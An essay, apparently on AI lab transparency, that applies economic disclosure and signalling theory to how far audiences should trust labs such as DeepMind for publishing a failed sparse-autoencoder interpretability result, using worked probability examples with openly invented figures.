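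Krieger's study is the best guide to how rival labs will behave because it is based on real decisions about expensive projects. DeepMind and Anthropic were using the same technology for similar purposes, the situation in which drug companies reacted most strongly. On this evidence, Anthropic should have been more likely to drop its own SAE research after DeepMind's post, but it kept using SAEs to test new models.

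The reaction might be weaker in AI for two good reasons. A phase II trial shows fairly clearly whether a drug works, whereas researchers disagreed about whether DeepMind's test was fair to SAEs. Krieger also found that companies paid less attention to rivals' failures when their own drugs were in the final stage of trials, and Anthropic was already using SAEs in its safety assessments. In any case, a single company's decision can't refute a finding about average behaviour.

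AI labs, like drug companies, probably read a competitor's failure mainly for what it tells them about their own work. This could save them a great deal of money, but it could also lead them to abandon a method too early if the test was poor. Krieger's results also fit the idea that companies take on riskier projects when several rivals are trying the same technology, because they expect to learn from one another. They can do this in drug development because news of failures comes out promptly. An AI lab that volunteers such news gives its competitors the benefit of an experiment they didn't pay for. A manager who cared only about staying ahead would have a reason to withhold the result even if publishing it didn't harm the researchers' reputations.

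## When should an audience trust a lab more for admitting failure?

Outsiders rarely see why a lab published or withheld a failure, so they must infer the reason from what the lab does. Economists worked out much of the relevant theory between 1973 and 1985, mostly by studying sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. A lab similarly knows more about how its experiments went than its readers do.

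### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, because the buyer can count the apples later, but may say nothing or something vague. If the box held three apples, the seller would get a better price by saying "at least three", so a sensible buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers assume the worst that the seller's words allow, the seller does best to give the exact number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has the strongest motive to mislead.

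On this theory, readers should assume the worst about a lab that has tested a safety method and says nothing about the result. But the theory applies only to statements that are easy to make and check. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check the doctor's claim, because "best" is too vague and a listener might need years of medical training to understand the doctor's real achievements. An AUROC score on public data is like the diamond's weight. A lab's statement that its research is making AI safer is more like the doctor's claim, so readers learn little from whether the lab says it.

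Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide data but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" about anything missing, and the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. Milgrom pointed out that this relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Outsiders usually can't tell when a lab is withholding results.

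He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a lab tests a method on ten tasks and puts three scores in its announcement, the lowest of which is 0.88. A careful reader should assume the other seven were 0.88 or less. Most funders and journalists read only the announcement, so they need this rule more than specialists do.

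### Why labs can still keep quiet

A lab has to spend researchers' time writing up a failure, and the report may help competitors. Robert Verrecchia added such a disclosure cost to the theory in 1983. Zhu's lecture slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, explain that a manager in Verrecchia's model publishes information only if it is better than some threshold. The threshold rises with the cost, according to Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001).

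When publishing hurts a lab, readers should still think less of a lab that stays silent, but they can't assume its result is the worst possible. Suppose labs' results are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and publishing hurts a lab as much as losing 10 points. A lab with a result of 20 ends up with 10 if it publishes. It also gets 10 if it stays silent, because readers expect silent labs to have results between 0 and 20, which average 10. So labs with results above 20 publish and the others don't. If publishing hurt twice as much, the threshold would rise to 40.

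Richardson also describes Verrecchia's later finding that the threshold for disclosure is lower when information is more precise, because withholding it does a firm more harm. A lab therefore has less reason to hide the result of a decisive test than the result of a noisy one.

Managers also withhold information that would be of no use to a competitor. One explanation in Dye (1985), *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Suppose the range of results is the same, there are no publishing costs, and only half of labs have finished their experiments. Labs with poor results can then hide among those that have nothing to report yet. Labs with results below about 41 stay silent, because readers should expect the silent group to average about 41. If 90% of labs have finished, fewer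 have nothing to report, and the threshold falls to about 24.

Dye's explanation fits failed safety research particularly well, because outsiders seldom know which experiments a lab has run. A missing model card is a much weaker fit, since everyone can see that the model exists.

In these theories, managers publish bad news only when silence would look worse. None of the theories requires anyone to be honest by nature, so publishing bad news proves nothing about a manager's character. Readers need another reason to trust a lab more for admitting failure.

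### Why the cost has to differ

An admission of failure that hurts a lab can be a reason to trust it more if the same admission would hurt a less trustworthy lab more. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed why this difference matters, using employers who can see job applicants' education but not their productivity. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would earn without studying. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than they would earn without studying. Only the more productive workers therefore study, and the employer can tell the two groups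 apart even if the education taught them nothing useful.

If education were equally hard for everyone, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Likewise, admitting failure is a reason to trust a lab more only if the admission would hurt an untrustworthy lab more than a trustworthy one. This could well be true, since a published failure gives readers a reason to re-examine the lab's other claims, and a lab that has exaggerated elsewhere has more to fear from that.

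In Spence's model of job-market signalling, employers eventually find out how productive each worker is and correct any mistaken beliefs about what education indicates. But readers may never learn about the failures a lab has hidden, so they could be wrong about its candour for years.

### A worked example

How much an admission of failure should raise trust depends on how much more often candid labs publish failures than guarded labs do. The figures below are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Half of labs are candid and publish 80% of their failures, while the other half are guarded and publish 10%. In both groups, 60% of projects fail.

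| Out of 100 projects | Candid labs | Guarded labs |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 40 | 40 |
| Failed, and the lab published the failure | 48 | 6 |
| Failed, and the lab kept quiet | 12 | 54 |

A reader who knows nothing about a project should put the chance that its lab is candid at 50%. Of the 54 published failures, 48 come from candid labs, so a published failure raises the chance to 89%. Of the 146 projects with no published failure, 52 belong to candid labs, so the absence of one lowers the chance to 36%. The drop is fairly small because many of those projects succeeded, so the lab had no failure to report. If readers knew that a project had failed and the lab had kept quiet, the chance would fall to 18% (12 out of 66). This is Dye's point that silence harms a lab more when people know it has something to disclose.

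Readers care about a lab's judgement as well as its candour. Suppose half of labs choose their projects well and 50% of those projects fail, while the other half choose badly and 70% fail. Suppose too that judgement is unrelated to candour, so both kinds of lab publish 45% of their failures on average. Per 100 projects, labs that choose well then publish 22.5 failures and labs that choose badly publish 31.5. A published failure therefore lowers the probability that the lab has good judgement from 50% to 42%.

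In this example, the audience comes to trust the lab's word more and its judgement less. Milgrom defines good news about something as news that is more likely the better that thing is. A published failure is more likely from a candid lab and less likely from one that chooses its projects well, so it is good news about the lab's candour and bad news about its judgement.

The result for judgement depends on candour and judgement being unrelated. If 70% of the labs that choose well are candid, compared with 30% of those that choose badly, a published failure raises the probability of good judgement to 58%. A link between candour and judgement is quite plausible, because researchers who are honest with themselves about bad results probably drop bad projects sooner. But a reader would need a reason beyond the admission itself to believe in that link.

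### Does candour about failures carry over to other claims?

Admitting a failure can make a lab's reported successes more believable. Suppose also, in the example, that guarded labs present a quarter of their failures as successes, while candid labs never do. When a lab that readers know nothing about reports a success, the chance that it is real is 84%. If the lab has already published a failure from another project, the chance is 96%.

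An audience would have no reason to trust a lab more for admitting failure if candid labs exaggerated their successes as often as guarded ones. A research team might also be scrupulous while the company's marketing department is not. Readers should then be more willing to believe the team's next paper, but not the company's advertising.

Readers also differ in how much they already trust the lab. Someone who already thinks there is a 90% chance that the lab is candid can only move up to 99%, while someone who starts at 10% should move to 47%. This may partly explain why the comments on DeepMind's post showed so little sign of a credibility gain. Many commenters already trusted the team, so they had little room to trust it more. The sceptics could have gained the most trust, but only if they accepted that a guarded lab would seldom publish such a post.

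### Counting only the failures that show

Candid and guarded labs in the table both fail in 60 of every 100 projects, but candid labs publish 48 of those failures and guarded labs publish 6. A reader who only counts published failures will wrongly conclude that candid labs fail eight times as often.

Critics can easily make the mistake of penalising a lab for its openness. Hendrycks and Hiscott drew partly on DeepMind's own reports for their list of disappointing techniques. They were judging a field rather than comparing labs, but anyone who used their list to rank labs would be marking DeepMind down for publishing its failures.

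The correction is to divide each lab's published failures by the share of failures it publishes. That gives 48 ÷ 0.8 = 60 for the candid labs and 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 for the guarded ones. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the shares. A lab could help by listing every project it started in a given year and the outcome of each. Readers would then know how many results to expect, which is close to the condition Milgrom's argument requires.

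### When outsiders have already found the flaw

If other researchers have exposed a method's weakness, even a guarded lab may decide it has to agree. Suppose guarded labs then confirm the failure 60% of the time, while candid labs still do so 80% of the time. An admission now raises the probability that the lab is candid from 50% to only 57%, and belief in its next reported success from 84% to only 86%.

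If the lab said nothing, the probability that it is candid would fall to 33%, so it loses more by staying silent than it gains by admitting failure. This matches the surveys of real people, which gave stronger evidence that denial does harm than that admission does good.

A late admission also does less harm to the lab's reputation for good judgement. If readers believed the outsiders, they already know that the project failed and have lowered their opinion of the lab's judgement to 42%, so they learn nothing more about its judgement when the lab confirms the failure.

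DeepMind faced outside evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but no pressure to announce that it was retreating from them. Its post therefore probably deserves more credit than if DeepMind had been forced to confirm a known failure, but less than if it had disclosed one that outsiders didn't know about.

### What makes credit more likely

An admission of failure is the strongest evidence of a lab's candour when candid labs would often make one and guarded labs hardly ever would. If guarded labs published 40% of their failures instead of 10%, an admission would raise the probability that a lab is candid to only 67%, rather than 89%. Labs that admit failures now may therefore get credit largely because so few others do. If every lab published its failures, doing so would earn a lab little trust, but readers would have much better information about which methods work.

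A lab earns more trust by reporting a failure before anyone else finds it, because a guarded lab would probably avoid doing so. A long delay makes the report less impressive. Zhu notes that disclosure may do less competitive harm over time, which would lower the threshold for publishing, so a lab may have waited until the information was no longer valuable.

When a lab reports that its method lost to a strong baseline, readers can be more confident that the lab wanted to know whether the method worked. A lab that wanted good news could have chosen a weak baseline and reported a success.

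The baseline can also protect the lab's reputation for judgement. In the example, labs that choose projects badly fail 1.4 times as often as labs that choose well (70% against 50%). A report of failure therefore gives readers no reason to think less of a lab's judgement if it also shows something at least 1.4 times as common in the failed projects of labs that choose well as in those of labs that choose badly. A rigorous test early in the project might qualify. DeepMind's team had a good baseline but later conceded that it was used late.

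Released data make an admission easier to check, like the number of apples in Grossman's box. If a lab releases no data and says only that its results were "mixed", readers who follow Grossman's logic will assume the worst that "mixed" allows. A lab whose failure was less serious can protect itself by publishing exact figures and the means to check them. DeepMind's experiment used an open model, SAEs that anyone could download and public collections of prompts, so outsiders could repeat much of it. They couldn't do the same with Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, however frank its researchers were about the results.

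A stated change of plan comes closest to meeting Spence's condition. A lab loses little by giving up a method it thinks has failed, but a lot by giving up one it secretly thinks works. Because a lab can announce a change without making it, readers have to see whether it follows through. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a related situation, in which a player announces an intended action to a series of opponents. The player's reputation is for honesty rather than for choosing any particular action. By that standard, it doesn't matter much whether a lab drops a method or continues with it, as long as it does what it said it would.

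DeepMind's team had deprioritised only fundamental SAE research, so it didn't break its word by releasing Gemma Scope 2. But people who had heard only that DeepMind was abandoning SAEs may have thought it had.

### Could a lab stage its candour?

A cynical lab could exploit the trust that admitting failure earns by picking a method that no customer cares about, publishing a frank account of why it failed, and then expecting people to believe its claims about its products. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. That person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from choosing to "cash in". *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, a more recent paper on the same kind of problem, describes how rational players can build reputations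 by imitating people who behave predictably, and a guarded lab could imitate a candid one in the same way.

The example can allow for this by separating harmless failures from damaging ones. Suppose candid labs publish 80% of both kinds, while guarded labs publish 60% of the harmless ones and 5% of the damaging ones. Admitting a harmless failure then raises the probability that a lab is candid from 50% to only 57%, the same as confirming a flaw that outsiders had found. Admitting a damaging one raises it to 94%, so guarded labs can easily mislead readers who give both kinds of admission equal credit.

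DeepMind's negative result on SAEs was mostly harmless to Google as a company because it didn't reflect badly on any of Google's products. Managers could therefore have approved the post reporting it without being especially committed to openness.

The researchers had much more to lose, because their work on SAEs was well known and they couldn't later dismiss it as a side project. Nothing suggests that anyone planned the post to win trust, either. It included unfinished notes, and a co-author was even more pessimistic in public, both of which would be odd in a publicity exercise.

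So the post justifies more trust in the team than in the company. Readers have good reason to give the team's next interpretability paper a little more credit. They have much less reason to do the same for Google's assurances about the safety of a new Gemini model, because those assurances come from different people and far more money depends on them.

An honest record on small matters can't fully solve Sobel's problem, since a lab that planned to exploit its reputation later would also be honest about small matters first. The temptation to mislead is presumably greatest when a lab has an expensive model ready and has to say whether it is safe. When the stakes are much higher than in the lab's past admissions, readers can limit the damage by asking for evidence that they or an independent group can check.

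Even a staged admission can be useful if the result is true, because other researchers learn that the method doesn't work and can spend their time on something else. They would make a mistake only if they stopped checking the lab's more important claims because of the admission. A lab would find it much harder to stage a report that a safeguard in its best-selling model had failed, because customers could leave the same day.
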